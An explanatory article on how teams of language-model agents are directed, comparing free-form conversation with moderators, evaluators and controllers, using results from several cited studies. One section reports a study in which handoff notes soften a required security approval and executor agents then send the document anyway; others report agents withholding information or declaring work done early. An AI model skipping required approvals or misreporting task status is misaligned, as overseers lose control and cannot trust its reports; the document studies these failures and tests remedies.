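# Evaluator-directed and free-form collaboration between language-model agents

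## Two ways to direct a team of agents

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that work on one task and exchange messages. Such teams write software, search the web, analyse company accounts and run scientific experiments. Designers can direct a team in two broad ways. In free-form conversation, each agent reads the shared messages and replies, and the team carries on until its members agree or run out of turns. In an evaluator-directed team, a separate component judges the work, and its judgment affects what happens next. Many real systems fall between the two approaches, and "evaluator-directed" is a description rather than an established term.

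### Agents, tokens and transcripts

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. In an example from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), one common method of splitting text keeps "beautiful" whole but cuts "Leiden" in two. Companies that sell access to models usually bill by the token.

A model on its own keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function from a prompt to an answer, f(p) → a. The prompt p has to contain everything the model should take into account, so a follow-up question requires sending the earlier exchange again. The prompt also has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. In the standard design, the computation grows with the square of the window's length.

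An agent is a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness builds each prompt, runs any tool calls the model outputs (such as a web search or a database query), adds the results to the record and calls the model again. This loop lets the agent act, observe the result and adjust.

In a team, the record also includes the other agents' messages, and the full record of those messages is called the transcript. Models don't retain it between calls, so the harness has to supply it again. In a conversation of twenty 500-token messages, the agents write 10,000 tokens in all, but they read 95,000 if every turn starts with a reading of all earlier messages. Many designs therefore pass on summaries or selected results, but agents then have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues,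 2025) calls this a coordination tax.

### One slow web service, two teams

Suppose an online shop's pages normally load in 0.2 seconds, but at 14:10 one day they start taking 2 seconds. Three agents have to find out why. One has the server logs, one has the recent code changes, and one has the performance data, such as processor load and response times.

In free conversation, the log agent starts by reporting that the logs have contained many database timeouts since 14:10. The code agent replies that a software release at 13:55 rewrote the database query behind the search page. The performance agent confirms that the timing fits. All three agree that the new query is overloading the database, and the conversation ends after a few messages. But the performance data show that the database's processor was nearly idle all afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with an overload. The performance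 agent does not mention this, and the other agents do not ask about it.

Now the team also has an evaluator, which accepts no cause until a test reproduces the slowdown. The evaluator puts the rewritten query, and nothing else from the release, on a test server and replays the traffic from the slow hour. Pages load in 0.2 seconds, so the evaluator sends the theory back to the agents with that result. The code agent then finds that the same release cut the number of simultaneous database connections from 50 to 5. That would explain the idle processor, because requests were queuing for a connection while the database had little to do. The test server takes 2 seconds per page with 5 connections and 0.2 seconds with 50, so the evaluator accepts this cause.

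Other teams can make the first team's mistake. *ECMR* (2026), which proposes a controller for discussions between agents, argues that agreement is an unreliable signal to stop when the agents share a model family, a prompt, sources or tools. Another round of discussion may only reinforce the same unsupported claim.

Still, the example overstates the evaluator's contribution. The second team also had a test server, a second round of work and an explicit standard of proof, and any of the three workers could have run the same test unprompted. The evaluator itself added only the requirement that the team run the test before finishing. Few studies separate the effect of such a requirement from the effects of the planning and extra computation that tend to come with it. This evaluator also checked the outside world for itself (out-of-band evaluation), whereas one that read only the agents' messages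 (in-band evaluation) might well have accepted the query theory.

### What an evaluator can decide

Evaluators can hold three powers, and a given evaluator may have only one of them.

A moderator decides who speaks, what the speakers see and when discussion ends. *Beyond Frameworks* (2025) compares a centralised form of collaboration, which gives an agent some of this control, with two forms without a moderator. In one of these, every agent contributes in every round, which can fill the discussion with redundant remarks. In the other, each agent decides whether to speak and to whom, and an agent that misjudges where the discussion is heading may leave out something critical, as the performance agent did. In the centralised form, an instructor agent chooses who speaks in each round and in what order. This reduces repetition, but the result depends heavily on the instructor choosing the right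 agents. A moderator on the web-service team could have asked the performance agent for anything that did not fit.

An acceptance check is the power to accept a piece of work or send it back. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives this power to a supervisor that watches a fixed pipeline of agents. Before one agent's output reaches the next, the supervisor can return it with feedback for the agent to redo. The supervisor can also let the output through with a note for the next agent.

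A controller chooses the next direction of work. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes one for automated experiments. After each round, a single model call reads a log of all previous rounds and picks one of four actions: start a new line from the clean baseline, extend the best solution with a new mechanism, refine that solution without adding one, or stop and deliver it. In the web-service case, a controller might abandon the database theory, or decide that the shop should undo the release and look for the exact cause later.

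These verdicts can be advisory, meaning that the workers may ignore them, or binding, meaning that they determine the next step. The supervisor in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* issues something close to both, since an agent can carry on as before after receiving a note but not after a rejection. Binding verdicts can also have limits. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, ordinary code can override the controller, for instance by preventing it from stopping when the best solution has improved in either of the last two rounds.

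Orchestration is easy to confuse with evaluation. An orchestrator assigns tasks and combines results, which it can do without judging any of the work. For example, it might give the logs to one agent and the code to another, then paste their replies into a report. Some orchestrators also evaluate. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific data analysis, a director agent sends each query to one specialised agent and reads the resulting report. It can repeat a query whose result was ambiguous, and it can end the round early once it has enough evidence for or against the hypothesis.

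An evaluator also differs from a judge that only scores finished work, as in a benchmark, because the evaluator's score affects how the work proceeds. *EMPA* (2026), a method for testing empathy in chatbots, uses separate agents for judging and for acting on the judgement. A judge agent assesses the state of the conversation at intervals, and a director agent uses those assessments to continue, adjust or end the interaction.

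### A formal description

Kim and colleagues define an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents, and E is the environment they share, which for the web service consists of the logs, the code, the monitoring data and the test server. C is the communication topology, or who can send messages to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, the rules for directing the agents, combining their outputs and ending the run.

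Each agent chooses an action from its history so far, the environment returns an observation, and the system appends both to the history:

α(t) = π(h(t)), o(t) = E(α(t)), h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (α(t), o(t))

Here α is the action, π the agent's decision function, h its history and o the observation. When the history outgrows the context window, the system truncates it. This loop is the whole system when A contains one agent, but when it contains several, C and Ω yield four architectures.

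| Architecture | Who can message whom | How the team reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a collector only | The collector joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | Rounds of debate lead to a consensus |
| Centralized | The orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator directs rounds of work and combines the results |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some links between workers | The orchestrator directs, and workers also consult each other |

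When there is an orchestrator, Ω also specifies how the orchestrator combines the workers' outputs, whether it can override their decisions, whether memory persists between rounds, and whether the run ends on consensus or at a quality threshold. In this scheme, an evaluator would appear as the power to override and the quality threshold. An orchestrator with neither is close to a pure planner.

Kim and colleagues also separate communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what agents do. In a centralized system the two are fairly distinct. The orchestrator coordinates by dividing up the task and monitoring progress, and communication consists of the findings sent back and forth. In a decentralized system one message does both. When the code agent wrote that the release had changed a query, it reported a fact and also directed the whole team to the database,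 though no agent ever decided that the database was the place to look.

The scheme also gives a rough count of model calls. If n agents take up to k steps each in every round, d rounds of debate need on the order of d·n·k calls, and r orchestrated rounds need about r·n·k plus another r for the orchestrator. Three agents taking ten steps over four rounds make about 120 calls either way, and the orchestrator adds only around four. Each of those extra calls can still take a lot of compute if the orchestrator has to read everything the workers produced.

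A team's topology does not determine who is in charge. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, argues that a label such as "star" or "hierarchical" obscures two independent choices: which links exist, and who selects the link used at each turn. Even together, these choices do not determine whether the central component judges anything. The centralized architecture of Kim and colleagues combines task division, monitoring and verification, so their finding that it helped a great deal on some tasks and hurt on others does not isolate the effect of evaluators.

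### Origins and mixed designs

The best-known early frameworks of both kinds date from 2023. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) aimed to have agents cooperate through conversation with little human guidance. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) reused the method and describes its steps. A person assigns roles to two agents, and another agent may make the task description more specific. Then one of the two, the "user", gives instructions and the other, the "assistant", carries them out until they reach a solution.

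*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) turned conversation into a general programming framework. An agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender, so the conversation runs without a special module to steer it. The conversation stops when it meets a termination condition. A developer can cap the number of automatic replies or instruct an agent to write "TERMINATE" once all tasks are complete. In the second case, a worker decides that the work is done.

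Two other frameworks rely on fixed procedures. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models its team on a software company, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. These agents exchange structured documents and diagrams instead of dialogue, because free conversation can distort information as it passes from one agent to the next. The engineer agent tests its code and retries after a failure, up to three times. This resembles an acceptance check, except that the engineer agent writes the tests itself.

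In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the order of the phases (design, coding, testing) but let agents converse within each phase. In each subtask, an instructor agent and an assistant agent talk until they reach consensus. Only the resulting solution passes to the next phase, because the full history could overfill the context window. In both frameworks, people set the sequence of work in advance, so no component had to decide during the run which phase came next.

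Mixed designs appeared early too. *AutoGen* itself includes a group chat manager. According to *ConvoGen* (2025), which uses it to generate artificial conversations, the manager prompts a model to pick the next speaker based on the conversation so far and the agents' names and descriptions, broadcasts the speaker's reply to the others, and then picks again. The agents write what they like, but only when the manager calls on them. The moderator in *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (2024) intervenes less often. Simulated experts discuss a topic with a human user, and the moderator steps in only after a set number of consecutive expert turns that merely answer or add detail. It then asks a new question, drawn from information the discussion has not yet used.

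Role names are a poor guide to how an agent directs a team. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (2024), which offers a taxonomy of such systems, describes the moderator as a central agent that usually stays neutral. In *Plurals* (2024), software for simulated group deliberation, a moderator only summarises what the others wrote. The instructor in *ChatDev* works in a pair with another agent, while the instructor in *Beyond Frameworks* decides who speaks. Akhbari describes a system called Glia, in which the supervisor has no tools, cannot see the code, and can only question and redirect a researcher agent. Akhbari also uses the word "evaluator" differently, for the component that scores a run from outside it, and uses "control policy" for the separate component that decides who acts next and when to stop.

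## How free-form conversation between agents works and fails

Free-form conversation takes very little machinery. The harness keeps one shared transcript and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the next speaker by a simple rule, such as taking the agents in turn.
2. Build that agent's prompt from its role, the task and the transcript so far.
3. Call the model and add the reply to the transcript.
4. Stop if the agents have agreed or if the reply contains a termination marker. Otherwise go back to step 1, up to a maximum number of turns.

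Free-form conversation has no step that tests whether the answer is right. It ends when the agents say they are satisfied, which tends to happen quickly. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) ran debates among three agents with different expert personas. On each turn, every agent wrote a message and said whether it accepted the current solution. An agent that disagreed had to propose another. In 99% of cases, the three agents reached a first agreement within two turns.

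In *The Collaboration Tax* (Weixiang Sun, Zehong Wang and colleagues, 2026), either of two agents could end the conversation by writing a marker and an answer. About 94% of the 17,600 conversations ended that way, and 4% hit a cap of 50 exchanges. Conversations that hit the cap scored 0.24 out of 1 on average, against 0.64 for those the agents ended themselves, though many of the teams that settled on an answer were wrong.

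### What conversation adds

The loop lets an agent ask a question that no designer foresaw, share a fact that only it has, or drop a plan that has stopped working. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps by putting teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game with 100 tasks, such as crafting a magic staff from wood that a teammate has to cut. The agents have different skills and starting items, and they cannot see each other's observations or past actions, so they have to coordinate through chat. Each agent takes one action per round, and sending a message counts as that action.

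With Gemini 3 Flash, teams that could chat completed 52% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for teams without chat and 28.6% for a single agent holding every role and item. Teams without chat did worse still when given a plan written by people, completing only 17.6%. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a plan stuck to their assigned steps and stalled when a teammate fell behind, while agents without one reacted to what they saw.

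In another variant, one agent read every message and coordinated the team. Success rose to 60%, and messages per task fell from 11.0 to 7.9. The gain in success may be only a couple of tasks, though. The baseline percentages look like counts out of about 35, the size of a subset the paper uses for other tests. Ordinary teams scored 54.3% on that subset, so if the coordinated teams played it too, they won 21 tasks to the ordinary teams' 19.

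Models that sent more messages did not consistently complete more tasks. Among the four main models, GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, 44.1 per task, and came third with 36% of tasks completed. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 11.0 messages per task, and DeepSeek R1-70B came last with 7.5. The models differ in many other ways, so this ranking does not show that GPT-5 Mini would have done better by sending fewer messages. Still, 26% of its actions on failed tasks were chat messages, each of which used up a move in the game. Shu and colleagues classified 61 faulty messages from Gemini's teams. The largest group (38%) was stale or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the staff was finished, and another 11% declared the task complete too early.

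The benchmark also measures what share of a team's actions were useful. A judge model starts from the action that achieved the goal and works backwards, marking every earlier action that helped make it possible. Gemini's teams score 0.32, which the paper describes as less than a third of all actions contributing to success. But every failed task counts as zero, so the score mostly reflects how often the teams failed. On the tasks that Gemini's teams completed, 61% of actions contributed, and the reported or implied figures for the other three models are between 57% and 65%.

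### What the agents have to read

Suppose n agents each speak once per round for R rounds, a message has m tokens and the task description has s tokens. There are nR turns in all. On turn k, the speaker reads the task and the k − 1 earlier messages, or s + (k − 1)m tokens. Adding up all the turns gives:

total input = nRs + m · nR(nR − 1)/2

With four agents, five rounds, 300-token messages and a 1,000-token task, the agents read 20,000 tokens of task description and 57,000 tokens of messages. In total, they read 77,000 tokens and write 6,000. The number of agents and the number of rounds enter the formula only as a product, so doubling either one raises the totals to 274,000 tokens read and 12,000 written. Tool results, private reasoning and a moderator that reads the whole transcript all add to these totals.

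Caching lowers the price, because each prompt repeats most of an earlier one and providers typically charge less for an opening they have recently processed. In the best case, only 6,700 of the 77,000 tokens are new (the task and nineteen messages, once each). If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the whole input costs about as much as 13,700 ordinary tokens. The saving is smaller when each prompt opens with a different role description, because different agents' prompts then no longer start with the same text. Caching doesn't shorten the prompts, so the last speaker still has to pick out what matters from nineteen messages.

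Designers can instead show each agent less of the conversation. Becker and colleagues gave their agents only the previous turn and the current solution. In the example above, a window of the last four messages would cut the reading to 41,000 tokens. The total would then grow in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square, but the agents would lose detail from earlier messages.

### Requirements that weaken as agents pass them on

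A summary can cause harm even when it omits nothing obvious. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Yiheng Sun, Huifei Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company document that needs security approval before anyone sends it to an outside party. A reviewer agent notes that the approval is missing. The handoff (the note to the next agent) describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The agent that carries out the work acknowledges the missing approval but asks to send the document anyway.

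The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. In every run, the reviewer correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote the handoff under one of several conditions, and an executor agent that could not see the original policy chose an action.

| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
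| Passed on the original record | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it, but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it through several summaries | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarising damaged the record most, but leaving approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. In a smaller set of runs with other models, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning weakened 2.9% of requirements, while Kimi-K2.5 weakened 63.2%.

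The proposed remedy is a record with four fields: whether the work must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may safely do in the meantime. For the document, the record would show that sending is blocked, security approval is missing, the security reviewers decide, and the agent may request approval. The researchers tested this on 64 handoffs, running each through two executor setups. Without repair, the executors recognised the obstacle 6.2% of the time and chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. With all four fields restored, they recognised it 99.2% of the time and never chose the forbidden action. The stop field mattered most, since recognition fell to 40.6% without it but stayed above 90% when any other single field was left out.

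Telling the executor to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the handoff was still just as misleading, and an evaluator that looks only at the final action would miss that. The next agent to read the handoff could make the same mistake.

These rates depend on the set-up. The executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone, which makes a softened requirement more dangerous than it might be elsewhere. The repair also copied the correct values from the original record, so a real team would need to have kept that record.

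### What two agents lose by splitting a problem

Agents that exchange information without a summariser can still fail to combine it. *The Collaboration Tax* measures this failure on 32 kinds of puzzle in three families: spatial (mazes and routes), relational (family trees and networks) and constraint problems (schedules and seating plans). The paper splits each puzzle into two partial views, neither enough to solve it. Eleven models tried the puzzles in several modes, with 50 runs per combination, and a program scored each answer from 0 to 1.

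In the solo mode, one agent sees the whole puzzle, answers, and can then revise once. The revision makes the comparison fairer, because an agent in a pair can reconsider after every message from its partner. In the paired mode, two copies of the same model each see one of two partial views and talk until one of them ends the conversation. The "collaboration tax" is the solo score minus the paired score. A third mode gives both partial views to a single agent, which has to merge them.

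| Puzzle family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Average relative loss from pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

Across all puzzles, the pairs scored 28% below the solo score. A single agent lost at most 0.05 points when it had to merge the two views, so most of the pairs' loss (80% to 86%, depending on the family) came from having to merge them through conversation.

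The revision step had little influence on these results. It raised the solo score by 0.006 for GPT-4o-mini, by nothing for GPT-5 and by 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper states that removing the step would widen the tax, but this looks like a mistake, since a lower solo score would narrow it.

Stronger models lose less by working in pairs. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, while GPT-5 went from 0.994 alone to 0.932 with a copy of itself. On constraint problems, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the same models working alone. Mixed pairs scored between pairs of the stronger model and pairs of the weaker one. GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model went first, whereas two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35. Considerably stronger models have come out since, and they probably lose less on puzzles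 of this difficulty.

To find where the conversations went wrong, a judge model coded four levels of information exchange:

- Grounding: every claim traces back to something one of the agents stated. On a street map, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns and so reported walls in the wrong places. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls.
- Querying: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o-mini agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 cells right.
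- Integration: a message combines the facts from both views before the agents settle on an answer. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents agreed on the first step through a maze and then ended the conversation, with no combined map and no route.
- Re-derivation: the agent that receives an answer recomputes it before the conversation ends. Another DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map, proposed a route through a square that the map marked as a wall, and ended the conversation in the same message.

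Two thirds of the failed conversations fell short on at least two levels, and 13% fell short on none. The judge model's labels agreed with the majority of four human experts fairly well on the first three levels and less well on re-derivation.

The researchers then added an instruction for each level to the agents' prompts: cite the source of every figure, ask a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before ending. Together, the instructions recovered about 38% of the tax (±14 points). The conversations took fewer turns but contained 43% more text. Removing the instruction to recompute the answer reduced the recovery most, to about 10%. That instruction amounts to an acceptance check that the agents perform on each other, so a prompt can provide some of the checking that a separate evaluator would.

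In *AgentWorld*, by contrast, teams beat a single agent by a wide margin, but a team can chop wood and mine ore in the same round, while a lone agent presumably gets one action per round. The puzzles in *The Collaboration Tax* involve only thinking, and one agent could have held all the information from the start. When information is private or too large for one context window, no single agent can work with all of it, so it is more useful to compare ways of communicating with each other than with a solo score. *The Collaboration Tax* also covers only pairs, so larger groups may behave differently.

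### Drift and conformity

Agents can also find a good answer and then make it worse as they keep talking. Becker and colleagues ran debates for seven turns, even though nearly all had reached agreement by the second. They scored the team's solution after each turn and counted a debate as "problem drift" if the last score was lower than the first.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, 97 of 1,119 debates ended worse than they began and 45 ended better, a net loss of 4.65 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 59 debates ended worse and 55 ended better. In translation, summarising and paraphrasing, 54% to 70% of debates ended with a lower score, but that score measures similarity to a reference text, so harmless rewording can lower it.

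Eight human experts examined excerpts from 170 debates that had drifted. The most common fault, found in 35% of cases, was a lack of progress, such as repetition and circular discussion. Unhelpful or excessive feedback came next, at 26%. Agents that had already agreed tended to keep proposing small changes, some of which spoiled the solution.

Becker and colleagues also tried a simple evaluator, another copy of the agents' model that compared successive solutions and flagged drift. On MMLU-Pro it caught 57% of real cases, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Redoing the flagged turns still reduced the loss over seven turns from 4.65 to 2.59 points. Stopping after the first turn would have avoided the loss, but also the gains in the 45 debates that improved. The debates used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, so current rates of drift may well differ.

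Agents do not reliably defend correct answers, which makes drift more harmful. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this largely to training on human feedback, which penalises confrontation and dissent. It also finds that copies of one model do better when each corrects its own work in isolation than when they debate without guidance. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from peers eliminated a correct minority view.

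Several results collected in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) suggest that this is hard to fix. Qu and colleagues found that models are easier to mislead than to correct, since wrong answers from peers caused more harmful changes than right answers caused helpful ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested remedies on 23 models, and the remedies that made a model resist wrong peers generally also made it less open to right ones. Letting the models reason first improved both resistance to wrong peers and openness to right ones when the models could work out the answer themselves, but the trade-off remained on GPQA and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

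Many of these experiments adapt a 1951 study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people heard a group give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. Participants went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of the critical trials. In the version used by *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the model sees the same wrong answer from seven earlier participants and must reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. This test is harsher than most conversations, where agents can explain themselves. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the measured effect does not depend on a speaker, which would make it less like social pressure and more like the influence of any answer in the prompt. The effect on a team is much the same either way, because every agent sees the earlier answers in the shared transcript.

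### Which failures an evaluator could catch

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 failure modes in teams of agents, based on a close reading of 150 traces, or records of runs. The annotators agreed closely on the labels. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including some with fixed procedures, so the failure modes are not specific to free-form conversation.

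The original taxonomy groups the modes into three categories. The table adds a second grouping, based on what an evaluator would have to see.

| Category | Usually visible in the transcript | Needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; not knowing when to stop | Losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; straying from the task; ignoring another agent's input | Withholding information; acting differently from the stated reasoning |
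| Task verification | Stopping too early; verifying little or nothing | Verifying incorrectly |

An evaluator that only reads messages could act on most entries in the middle column. For example, it could end a repetitive discussion or reject an answer that nobody has checked. It would have trouble noticing withheld information, such as the idle processor in the web-service example, because nothing in the transcript shows that anything is missing.

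Spotting a failure does not always fix it. If the harness has cut off the early part of the conversation, an agent told to redo its work will get the same incomplete prompt. If the task specification is wrong, an evaluator that enforces it will make agents follow the mistake.

Incorrect verification may be the hardest failure mode to deal with, because the team has already performed a check and trusts the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to automated investigations with three newer models, and incorrect verification was the mode whose frequency differed most between failed and successful runs. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap is true by definition, since a run that checks a wrong answer and then delivers it has verified incorrectly.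 The agents may also not have conversed freely, so the figures are weak evidence about whether conversation causes the problem. Still, the models' checks were often faulty, even in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, and an evaluator built on the same model could make the same errors.

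## Moderators that choose who speaks and when discussion ends

A moderator that controls the whole discussion repeats four steps:

1. Read the round of messages that has just ended.
2. Choose which agents speak next, and in what order.
3. Write a summary of the discussion so far, which every agent reads.
4. After the chosen agents have spoken, go back to step 1, or stop and give the team's answer.

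The shared summary keeps prompts short, but every agent that relies on it misses whatever the moderator leaves out. If a moderator on the web-service team didn't mention the idle processor, the log agent and the code agent might never receive that information.

Some moderators do only some of the four jobs. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) splits the work between a moderator, ordinary code and a separate summariser. In its discussion tool, a person debates a question, such as whether AI should make medical decisions without human oversight, with two agents running on different models. The moderator at first struggled to enforce all the turn-taking rules, so code now enforces some of them. Nobody speaks twice in a row, the person speaks at least once every three turns, and each model speaks at least once every five. The moderator picks the next speaker only when these rules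 leave a choice.

Another agent, which takes no part in the discussion, fills a side panel with a summary, the points of agreement, the open questions and a map of the arguments. The panel is for the person, so a mistake in it won't necessarily affect what the agents write next. All twelve people who tried the tool found it easy to use, but the trial did not compare it with an ordinary chatbot.

### Nine ways to run the same discussion

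*Beyond Frameworks* comes closest to a direct test of moderation. It varies four features of a discussion:

- Governance: a moderator (the paper's "instructor") runs the discussion, or the agents run it themselves.
- Participation: every agent speaks in every round, each agent decides whether to speak, or the moderator picks the speakers.
- Interaction: the agents speak simultaneously, one by one in a set order, one by one in a random order, or only to peers they choose.
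- Context: the agents read the whole of the last round, the last round plus their own summary of the discussion, or the moderator's summary.

Some combinations make no sense, such as a moderator's summary without a moderator. The paper tests nine combinations, two of them with a moderator. Unmoderated teams stop when the agents agree, or take a majority vote if they reach the round limit. In moderated teams, the moderator decides when to stop and what the answer is. Every agent runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

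One task is to predict how a patient's hospital stay ended: the patient went home, went home with nursing or other services, moved to a care facility, or died. Five agents each hold one part of the record: the summary of the stay, the operations, the test results, the medications or the social history.

In the other task, the agents check a claim, and each holds one sentence of evidence. One example is the claim that season 5 of the television series *Ray Donovan* was its last. One agent's sentence reports that the network cancelled the series after seven seasons, and the other five sentences don't settle the question, so that agent has to convince the rest.

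To weigh accuracy against cost, the paper defines a token-accuracy ratio:

TAR = accuracy / (α · I + β · O)

I and O are the average numbers of input and output tokens per question. The weights are α = 1 and β = 4 because a GPT-4o output token cost four times as much as an input token. On discharge prediction, the most accurate unmoderated team scored 59.8% and used 15,057 + 4 × 3,046 = 27,241 weighted tokens per question. The most accurate moderated team scored 58.8% and used 4,867 + 4 × 841 = 8,231. The moderated team was therefore more than three times as efficient, with 7.1 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 weighted tokens compared with 2.2 for the unmoderated team.

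The ratio is a poor guide on its own because it can favour bad answers that use few tokens. Random guessing would score about 25% on discharge prediction and use almost no tokens, so its ratio would beat every team's. Looking at accuracy and token use side by side makes more sense.

| Setting | Discharge accuracy | Weighted tokens | Fact-checking accuracy | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
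| No moderator, simultaneous, last round only | 50.7% | 34,399 | 49.3% | 36,059 |
| No moderator, set order, last round only | 57.8% | 9,886 | 70.4% | 17,981 |
| No moderator, random order, last round only | 45.2% | 14,039 | 68.8% | 20,504 |
| No moderator, simultaneous, own summaries | 46.2% | 114,672 | 81.4% | 47,194 |
| No moderator, set order, own summaries | 59.8% | 27,241 | 84.4% | 26,892 |
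| No moderator, random order, own summaries | 46.7% | 36,073 | 77.9% | 24,729 |
| No moderator, agents choose whom to address, own summaries | 50.8% | 583,215 | 86.4% | 54,585 |
| Moderator, simultaneous | 46.2% | 22,767 | 86.9% | 4,071 |
| Moderator, set order | 58.8% | 8,231 | 85.4% | 4,667 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 57.8% | 1,797 | 90.5% | 503 |

On fact-checking, the best moderated and unmoderated teams differed by half a point, but the unmoderated agents wrote 12.5 times as many tokens (6,125 against 490). The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

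On discharge prediction, speaking order mattered far more than moderation. Teams that spoke one by one in a set order scored 57.8% to 59.8%, with or without a moderator, while all other teams scored 45.2% to 50.8%. The agent with the summary of the stay was by far the best at the task on its own, and perhaps the set order gave it a useful position. Teams whose agents chose whom to address used the most computation, talking for almost ten rounds on average, and still got only half the cases right.

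### Where the savings came from

The fairest comparison is between moderated and unmoderated teams with the same speaking pattern, where the unmoderated agents wrote their own summaries. When agents spoke in order, the moderated team used 30% as many weighted tokens as the unmoderated team on discharge prediction and 17% as many on fact-checking, and accuracy differed by one point. When agents spoke simultaneously, the moderated team used 20% as many on discharge prediction and 9% as many on fact-checking. Its accuracy was the same on discharge prediction and 5.5 points higher on fact-checking.

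Even these pairs differ in several ways, because the moderator chose the speakers, wrote the summaries, decided when to stop and picked the answer. The summaries probably contributed little, because discussions in three of the four moderated results averaged only 1.03 to 1.16 rounds. At most 16% of those discussions reached a second round, where a summary of the first could be used. Early stopping probably explains more of the saving, at least on fact-checking, where unmoderated teams averaged between 2.0 and 6.3 rounds.

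*Beyond Frameworks* also does not specify whether its totals, which count tokens processed "by the agents", include the moderator's own tokens. They may well be included, since moderated teams wrote more per round than unmoderated teams that spoke in the same pattern and wrote no summaries. If they are not, the moderated teams' advantage on discharge prediction could disappear. The unmoderated team that used the fewest weighted tokens on that task scored 57.8% and used only 1,655 more than the best moderated team. A moderator that read one round of 840 tokens and wrote 200 would add 1,640 weighted tokens. On fact-checking, the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

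A bigger problem for the case for moderation is that a single agent with all the evidence did about as well on discharge prediction while using less than a quarter of the weighted tokens, and it beat every team on fact-checking. The paper marks the ratio as not applicable to single agents, but the same formula gives this agent 32 points per 1,000 weighted tokens on discharge prediction and 180 on fact-checking, compared with 7.1 and 21 for the best moderated teams.

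An agent that saw only the summary of the patient's stay did even better on discharge prediction, scoring 60.8% using 977 weighted tokens. In the paper's example, that summary ends by mentioning the patient's discharge to rehab, which nearly reveals the answer.

Moderation therefore made discussion more efficient, but neither task needed a team. All the evidence for a patient fitted into a prompt of about 1,300 tokens. A better test would use more material than one agent can read, or tasks that take many steps, as larger tests with tool-using agents do.

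### Silencing an agent

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) looks more closely at the choice of speakers. Three small models forecast over two rounds how 20 world events would affect US inflation, with five repeats per event. In the moderated version, a judge model scored the messages after the first round. In the second round, agents with higher scores tended to speak earlier, and the agent with the lowest score had to stay silent.

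| What agents saw | Messages that took a stance on a peer | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages in the same round | 32.0% | 0.434 |
| The previous round | 28.2% | 0.359 |
| The previous round, with ranking and silencing | 25.6% | 0.647 |
| Nothing from other agents | Not applicable | 0.325 |

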